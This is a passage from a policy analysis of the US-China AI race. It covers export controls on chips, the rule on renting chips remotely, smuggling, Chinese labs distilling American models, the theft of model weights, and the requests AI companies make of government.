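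So far the measurements show little sign of compounding. The average gap grew from three months to four between Epoch AI's two estimates, and from about 7 points to 8 on its index. Other analysts find that the gap has narrowed. Anthropic would reply that Chinese developers have kept up by exploiting loopholes in the controls and copying American models, and that the advantage would show if Washington stopped both. That is plausible, and there may soon be evidence on it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States acts against remote access and distillation. If the gap grew to nine months and kept growing, that would be good evidence for compounding. If it stayed near four months despite effective enforcement, the more likely explanation would be that good ideas spread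 anyway.

### Electricity, factories and customers

China may already lead in other things that determine how much a country gains from AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* observes that Chinese developers, short of chips and guided by Beijing's priorities, are competing in areas other than building the most capable model. China's clearest advantage is electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a building programme that could help China narrow the gap in AI. Cheap power makes up for some of the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, but a data centre still needs chips, and China is currently much shorter of chips than of power. The advantage would matter more if Chinese chip production grew rapidly or American developers could not get enough power for their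 chips.

China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) argues that stopping chips from leaking to China does not address this broader problem of competitiveness. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that an American survey had favorable results for China on AI in the physical world. Bauschard's point about drones implies that these strengths directly affect military power.

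It is harder to say which country leads in adoption. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one, and in September Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored only three points lower. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread around the world. Anthropic says that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than the best closed ones. But a company that wants software to sort its invoices would gain little from the last four months of progress and may well choose the cheaper model.

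## Whether export controls hold

In early December 2026, Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They could buy the older H200 if the US government approved the sale, and a new rule was about to make it much harder to rent either chip abroad. Many restricted chips had reached China anyway. Chinese executives say the controls hurt, but the US government has loosened and tightened them several times in two years, which makes their full effect hard to measure.

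### Which chips and machines need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It publishes a list of goods that nobody may send to certain countries without a licence, and it decides each application under a stated review policy. An applicant should expect a refusal if the policy is a "presumption of denial", but BIS might approve the application if the policy is case-by-case review. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

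BIS rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used.

An H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives its total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some chips with a lower TPP also need one if their performance is high relative to their silicon area.

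| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | Sales to China in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but American export law still applies to them because the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or software. The rule also lets BIS restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese chip designers such as Huawei.

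The controls on machines matter most for lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and China cannot legally obtain them. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) credits the first Trump administration with pressing the Netherlands for that restriction. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. These can make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and adds defects. DUV machines need spare parts and visiting engineers, so a ban on servicing would affect machines that China already owns.

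### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Export law developed to control goods, software and technical data that cross a border. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, only the results of the computation reach China. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. Hardly anyone at the time was renting tens of thousands of chips to train one program.

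The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves most of that opinion in place and controls the hardware instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

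Twelve million equals only about 760 H200s. A developer using that many chips at 40% of their peak speed would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. So the rule, if BIS enforces it, prevents large training runs by this route. It restricts smaller jobs less, because data centres count together only if they are linked to work as one. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips at each of a hundred unconnected sites to serve customers or run experiments.

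Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the curbs. That could be a large gap. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs some of the world's biggest recommendation systems and also trains frontier models, and a data-centre operator may find it hard to tell which of the two a rented chip is being used for.

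### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Biden administration introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified them by citing China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to monitor its citizens. The first version restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted H100 but had slower links to other chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

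BIS closed that gap a year later by dropping the test of link speed in a revision that took effect on 17 November 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the revision also required exporters to notify BIS about certain chips just below the limit, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. From then on, Alibaba could not buy restricted chips for its own data centre in Singapore, though it could still rent them in another company's data centre. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* widened the controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

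In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), which divided countries into three tiers and would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not produce one, and it formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026. Exporters spent the 18 months in between unsure which parts still applied.

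The reversals over particular chips were faster. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits. It calculated slowly but could read its memory faster than an H100, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant licences. Nvidia then agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

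The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra urged senators to keep the H200 out of China. Six days later, President Trump announced that he would allow sales there in return for 25% of the revenue. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second to case-by-case review. This covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Blackwell chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely.

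The rule also caps shipments of a product to China at 50% of the volume that goes to American customers, according to BIS. If all chips followed that formula, the American advantage could fall from about 9 to 1 today to 2 to 1. The rule reduces the advantage by less than that because American companies now mostly buy newer chips, which it excludes.

Remote access took longer to address. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, but that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop serving existing customers. The November rule reversed much of that. BIS normally writes its own rules, but it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past deployments contestable.

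Congress meanwhile tried to write the controls into law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act concerns ways of checking where exported chips end up. The MATCH Act is meant to align allies' controls on chipmaking machines with American ones.

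The bills gained support in November. CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that the Speaker of the House saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach all three bills to the defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Both chambers still have to vote, but the measures have a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

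### How many chips get through

Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. At roughly $300,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 65,000 chips. If the charges are true, the group diverted an amount of computing power equal to most of what Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's whole site at Horinger.

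The Supermicro case fits Amodei's view that smugglers would struggle to hide a very large trade, since prosecutors found one worth $2.5 billion. But Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips are in China, which is hard to square with his view. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws around 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them, worth well over $20 billion. They would also provide more computing power than all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. If most of the restricted chips entered China without a licence, Amodei was too optimistic about how much smuggling border controls can stop.

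The US government has not published a total for chips smuggled into China, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the scale of shipments was still unknown after Huang testified to Congress in December. Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) reports that investigators are looking into whether companies illegally rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Chips sold with a licence add as much to China's computing power as smuggled ones, and Nash also describes documents showing that the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

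Chinese developers may have relied on renting chips abroad as much as on smuggling to train their best models. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was legal at the time. It also cited reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on chips banned from sale to China. Three of China's leading developers therefore appear to have trained their best models on American chips that the controls were meant to keep from them. The considerable trouble and expense they went to suggests that they found Chinese chips inadequate, though critics can take their success in getting American ones as proof that the controls failed.

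On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its chips to use a tool that verifies users' identity and location (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). This would help against fraud by the final user, but less so if the data-centre operator is part of the scheme.

### What the controls have cost Chinese developers

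Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of computing power is a main obstacle to building better models, and they blame export controls for it. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". These statements are fairly good evidence, because an executive who wanted Washington to drop the controls would do better to call them useless, as Chinese officials and state media tend to. But executives also have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it gives them an excuse to offer investors when a model disappoints.

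The best test of remote access is only beginning. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). A longer cycle would widen the American lead even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, because the lag keeps growing between releases. If L is the lag on release day and T the time between releases, the average lag is

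L + T/2.

Moonshot's latest open-weight model was 64 days behind when the company published it. Its average lag would be about five months if it released a model every six months, and about eight months if it released one a year. On these figures, the remote-access rule could add three months to the lead over Moonshot. But the estimate comes from a company with an interest in the outcome, through anonymous sources, and it assumes that Moonshot finds no other chips.

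DeepSeek's experience, however, suggests that export controls may not hold. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and "substantial" is vague. But serving customers on Huawei chips frees some Nvidia capacity for training. DeepSeek also published the code, so other Chinese companies can switch to Huawei chips more easily.

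### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang told Congress in December that Nvidia wanted to keep America in the lead and that selling chips to China would help (AsiaOne, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). His central argument is that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

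Export controls could help Huawei by protecting its market. Chipmakers improve by making chips in volume and finding out why some fail, and they need steady sales to pay for the next design. Alibaba and ByteDance would have little reason to buy Huawei's worse chips without the controls, even if Beijing wanted them to. The controls lead their engineers to adapt software to Huawei's hardware, as DeepSeek has done. After years of that work, the companies may not switch back when Nvidia's chips are available again. Nvidia's greatest advantage is arguably its software, which nearly every AI developer knows how to use. China has a large share of those developers, and the controls push them to build an alternative.

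Once Huawei has good chips and mature software, it can sell both to the rest of the world. Nvidia would then face a strong rival in the countries that Anthropic wants to see building on American AI, and it would have less revenue for research because it had lost the Chinese market. The controls would have delayed China by a few years and helped to create a competitor that American law couldn't restrict.

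Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) agree with Huang that restrictions speed up domestic alternatives, but the newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has its own motives for opposing them. A more independent source is Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It finds that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

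### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answers that Beijing was already doing everything it could to build its own chip industry. The Chinese government set up its national chip investment fund and its Made in China 2025 strategy years before the controls, so on this view selling it chips would not have persuaded it to stop. Chhabra told the Senate that the Communist Party would let China depend on American chips only until it could make its own. He compared the sales to 5G telephone networks, where he said foreign technology filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies could drive out their competitors.

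Beijing's treatment of the H20 supports him. When Washington allowed the sales, Chinese regulators discouraged them, which would be surprising if access to American chips kept the government dependent. But this part of the reply deals only with what the Chinese government wants. Huang's argument also concerns Chinese companies, which preferred Nvidia for as long as they could get its chips. Controls gave those companies a reason to want Huawei to succeed, as the government already did.

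Anthropic's other argument, that demand alone can't produce advanced chips, is stronger. Chinese factories lack EUV machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, so a protected market is worth much less to Huawei than it would be to a company that could expand freely. The chip controls therefore depend on the controls on chipmaking machines. Huang would probably be right if Washington blocked chip sales but allowed machine sales, because Huawei would then have both the customers and the means to supply them.

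The arithmetic also supports Anthropic's position for the next few years. A ban reduces China's computing power as long as it keeps out more computing power than it adds through Chinese production. CFR estimates that three million H200s would provide more than all the chips China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If CFR is right, sales on that scale would leave China with more computing power until then than a ban would, even if China would have made no AI chips without the controls.

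Much of the dispute therefore depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a delay of a few years may be all that the company's plan needs, and that delay is worth having even if it leaves Huawei stronger in 2035. If it takes until 2040, the controls will have stopped working long before, and Huang's warning about the world market deserves much more weight. Wessner's finding that controls cause delay is compatible with either position.

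### What data would settle the dispute

Chinese chip production depends on two bottlenecks. The number of AI chips China can make in a year is the smaller of

wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

and

high-bandwidth memory available ÷ memory per chip.

A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. About 80 dies of the size common in AI chips fit on a standard wafer, and Huawei's 910C uses two. If Chinese factories devoted 5,000 wafers a month to the 910C, they could make 960,000 chips a year at a yield of 40%, or 1.44 million at 60%. But if China had enough memory for only 800,000, the higher yield would not increase output. Epoch AI thinks memory is Huawei's tighter constraint, so news about Chinese memory factories is a better guide to chip output over the next two years than news about yields.

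Public estimates of Chinese chip output are poor. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were around four times as capable as China's best and that companies likely made about a hundred times as many of them. Together, those numbers put Chinese output at about 0.25% of American output. Five months later, Anthropic put Huawei alone at 4% of Nvidia's output for 2026, 16 times as much. The two comparisons cover slightly different things, but not different enough to explain so large a gap. Either the first estimate was far too low or Chinese production was growing fast enough to prove Huang right.

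Anthropic's forecast that Huawei's share will fall to 2% in 2027 does not refute Huang either. If Nvidia's output tripled that year, Huawei could increase its own by half and still see its share fall from 4% to 2%. Huang claims that controls make Chinese output grow faster than it otherwise would. To test this, analysts would need yearly figures for wafers, yields and memory from before and after each change in the rules. The H20 and H200 reversals offer a rough experiment. If Chinese companies cut their orders from Huawei when American chips became available and raised them again when the supply stopped, then the controls do increase Huawei's revenue.

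Huawei's exports would also help show who is right, because Huang and Anthropic disagree about what would increase them. Huang expects restrictions to lead Huawei to sell chips around the world. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, Huawei sells abroad because Washington loosened the restrictions, which lets China use American chips at home and export its own. Large exports by Huawei despite tight controls would support Huang. If China stays short of chips and Huawei exports few, that would support Anthropic for now.

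### Rules that have to last

Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and powerful AI may arrive later than that. Its plan therefore depends on export controls surviving changes of mind within one administration and then a new president in January 2029. Both the Biden and Trump administrations kept the basic ban on the best chips, and the rules have generally tightened since 2022. But the government stopped defending the diffusion rule after four months, and the ban on the H20 lasted only three months.

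Even a short lapse in export controls does lasting damage, because the chips sold during it keep working for several more years, and a future president who restored the controls could not get them back.

A law would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, which is why supporters of the controls care so much about the defence bill. But the AI Overwatch Act guarantees its ban for only 18 months. If it becomes law this December, the guarantee would expire in mid-2028, when Anthropic expects the lead to matter most.

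Allied governments would have to keep the rules in place for just as long, and some of them bear more of the cost. ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024. The Netherlands has never let it sell EUV machines there, but further limits on DUV machines and their servicing would reduce sales that are still legal. Japanese equipment makers are in a similar position. An American president can threaten to restrict these companies' use of American parts. The threat works as long as the companies can't replace those parts and their governments don't retaliate.

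Southeast Asia poses a different problem because its governments gain from data centres and have no strong reason of their own to keep Chinese customers out. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered companies that operate there, provided the exporters report their shipments. A Malaysian company must wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can buy without one. Washington is asking the countries covered by the rule to police the trade and to build their economies on American AI. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licence requirements.

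## Whether models and methods can be kept from being copied

American developers can lose part of their lead even if no more chips reach China, because rivals can copy their models and methods. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can make up most of it overnight by copying.

| Route | What a rival gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Some of the abilities of a model on sale | A model of its own and chips to train it |
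| Theft of weights | An exact copy, perhaps of an unreleased model | Chips to run it |
| Leaked methods | Knowledge of how to train a better model | Engineers, data and chips for training |
| Open publication | Published methods, or an exact copy of a model that is usually not the best | Chips to run or retrain it |

A rival that copies a model or method still needs chips, which nobody can copy. Parrack estimates that the United States could still run about nine times as much AI as China if both countries had equally good models.

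### What American companies allege

Distillation requires only the ability to use the stronger model. A developer can train its own model on the stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model write practice problems or grade the weaker model's work during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the outputs of its model, Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it.

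Defense One (2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, "including through new, obfuscated methods". Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic has since reported much larger campaigns. In June it told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, the radio station WDEZ reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved models of the Fable or Mythos class, the company's most capable.

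All these figures come from companies that say they are the victims. Distillation is also hard to count because resellers mix it with ordinary customers' requests, and some of the increase may reflect better detection. But there is little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, since some say so in print. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) publishes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and making 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model.

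### Washington's response and Beijing's

In a memo published on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The office promised to share information with American companies, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) mocks the last promise as a commitment to think about acting.

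A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the networks that sell them access. It would publish a list of attackers and decide whether to put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The president could also choose to freeze their property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April.

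Just Security defends this discretion because a president can offer to withhold sanctions if a company stops. But the threat works only if Chinese companies believe it. In June, Reuters reported that the administration planned to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. MeriTalk reports that in September the FBI and two other federal agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six named Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024.

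In public, Chinese responses have been scornful. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that distillation is a standard way to compress models and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Chinese regulators were more accommodating at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, they defended distillation and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

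Tian is right that the technique is standard, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs without permission, so a company that does this breaks its contract, and using fake accounts to do it is even harder to defend. OpenAI's position is also a little awkward, because it objects when others train on its outputs but has asked the US government for the right to train on copyrighted works.

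### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic made a weaker claim than the official's in February, saying that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on distillation. Its May paper quotes a state-owned Chinese outlet that called distillation the "back door" Chinese laboratories rely on. Just Security calls for sanctions on the companies but concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any of them.

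Anthropic's own counts don't fit the official's view well. MiniMax made about four fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, but Moonshot, which made about a quarter as many, now has the best open-weight model. DeepSeek made 150,000, less than 1% of the total. However, these counts cover only Claude, and 150,000 exchanges could still have helped DeepSeek a lot, since the Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 well-chosen answers were worth training on.

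Distilled answers can't replace the bulk of a model's training data. The federal agencies mention billions of tokens, whereas DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion. The answers are more useful late in training, when a model learns to reason, write code and use software tools, and Anthropic says the Chinese companies were after those skills. The White House accepts that distilled models lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

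Judging by the compute figures, distillation may also explain less of the gap than the official suggests. The difference in computing power between leading laboratories could by itself produce a lag of about five months, close to the measured gap. That estimate rests on guesses, so copying may still play a large role.

The most direct evidence that distillation matters comes from Z.AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. An unnamed source blamed this partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. That same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model, and said a new design let the model match others around three or four times its size. If both accounts are right, Z.AI has relied on the outputs of American models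 but has also made advances of its own.

Distillation therefore probably explains part of why Chinese companies are so close behind, especially in coding, but the evidence doesn't support calling it the main cause. Events in 2027 may not settle the question, because the remote-access rule took effect just as the safeguards were improving. The best test would be whether a Chinese company with plenty of chips still fell behind.

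### Selling access while keeping a lead

Anyone who can use a model can record its answers and use them to train another one. A developer that sells its best model around the world, as OpenAI's plan requires, therefore lets competitors collect the model's answers as training data.

Anthropic has given up some sales to limit copying. In September 2025 it extended its ban on customers in China to companies elsewhere with Chinese majority owners. Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. But no other frontier developer had such a rule when he testified, so a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could try one of Anthropic's competitors.

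The ban did not prevent the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, which began seven months later. Uren describes a grey market in which students, professors and programmers in China buy access to Claude for 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers can afford these discounts partly because they sell records of their customers' questions and answers to model developers. A Chinese company could therefore get training data without opening an account, and ordinary users would help pay for the network that supplied it. Uren doubts that Washington can dismantle a market this profitable.

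American companies could detect more of the traffic by pooling what they know. Just Security reports that they share little because their lawyers fear that antitrust law might forbid competitors from exchanging such information. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declare narrow cooperation on security legal, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

A government could also restrict the model itself. The United States briefly applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, lifting them at the end of June. Uren thinks the controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept practically everyone from using the models.

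Developers can delay a model's general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because competitors can't distil a model they can't use. If a developer keeps a model to itself for six months and a competitor needs three months after release to train on its outputs, the competitor gets those abilities nine months after the developer did. But the developer earns nothing from its best model during those six months, and another American company may release one as good.

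### Stealing a model's weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, and could steal one that the developer has never released. The file is also small. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the size planned for GLM-5.5, takes up about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a single hard drive.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways attackers might reach a model's weights and defined five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that no developer could reach the highest level at the time and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

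When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Slower transfers give defenders more time to notice a theft. Sending three terabytes takes less than seven hours at a gigabit per second but four weeks at a hundredth of that speed. Anthropic designed the controls mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated state operations.

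Parrack wrote in October 2026 that frontier developers were still not on track to secure themselves against a state. He cites the RAND study for this, so part of his evidence is more than two years old. He also says pacing would give developers more time to improve their security. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

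A larger American lead gives China more reason to steal a model's weights, because the theft would advance it further. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a thief who took a newly released American model today would gain about four months over what anyone can download. If Anthropic achieved its target of a 12 to 24 month lead, the same theft would gain China one or two years.

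### Leaked methods and published models

If better methods have driven most of the recent progress, as Kaplan reports, they may be worth more to a rival than any single model. They are also harder to guard, because an employee can remember the main idea of a new training method and take it to another job.

Developers could keep more secrets by hiring fewer foreigners, but they would lose some of their best researchers. Chhabra himself told the Senate that the United States benefits enormously from attracting talent from abroad, including many Chinese nationals. Secrecy also has limits, because just knowing that something works helps a competitor. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model within months.

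Publication spreads methods and models without any theft. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security, argues that a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from American models and others then pick them up from published designs and open weights. If so, blocking Moonshot's access to Claude would do little to keep those capabilities from a company that builds on Moonshot's open-weight model, Kimi. Sanctions on Moonshot wouldn't remove the copies others have already downloaded, and they would create legal problems for American companies whose products run on Chinese open-weight models.

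American developers can also study what Chinese companies publish. The company that is behind usually learns more from the other's work, so open publication tends to shrink a lead even when both sides do it. Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, which should slow copying by both American developers and other Chinese companies.

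## What the plans assume about the American and allied governments

Anthropic and OpenAI need much more from governments than chip controls, including electricity, permits, contracts, protection from spies and new laws. By December 2026 the Trump administration had granted much of what helps American companies build AI faster, but had imposed almost none of the rules meant to make them build it carefully.

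### What the companies ask for

OpenAI's biggest request is for electricity. In an October 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because most of its new capacity was solar and wind, which usually run well below their maximum. Lehane proposed a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year, ten times what OpenAI had committed to building through its whole Stargate project. To reach the target, OpenAI wanted tax credits for data centres and their suppliers, government loans, a strategic reserve of copper and other materials, and faster environmental reviews. Anthropic also supports building more power stations, but Amodei thinks AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices they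 cause.

The two companies disagree more about state laws. In March 2025 Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and proposed exempting companies from state rules on frontier model safety if they voluntarily worked with the federal government on testing and security. The exemption would give companies a reason to cooperate, but no official could make them fix the problems that the tests found.

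Anthropic opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it offered no federal rules in return. The Senate voted the moratorium down 99 to 1 in 2025. Anthropic said it would prefer one national standard but thought Congress was too slow, so it backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures.

In June 2026 Amodei asked for outside testing as well as disclosure. Testers would check every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that worsens these dangers. The government could then block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks. Parekh describes Amodei's latest proposals as a federal minimum, which would leave states free to pass stricter laws.

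Both companies also want the government as a customer. Lehane complained that federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. He later proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres for defence and intelligence work, built partly with private money. Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon and offered Claude to civilian agencies for $1. OpenAI wanted the government to share classified intelligence about threats to help protect against espionage. Amodei wanted similar help, but he would also require developers of advanced models to have strong security.

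Since September 2026, some developers have also wanted legal protection to slow down together. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and a pact to delay better models could look like one, so Amodei wants the government's support. Leicht and Singer (2026) say in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the government would also have to write the agreed limits into law, because otherwise one company could ignore them and leave the world facing almost as much risk as before.

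### What Washington has granted

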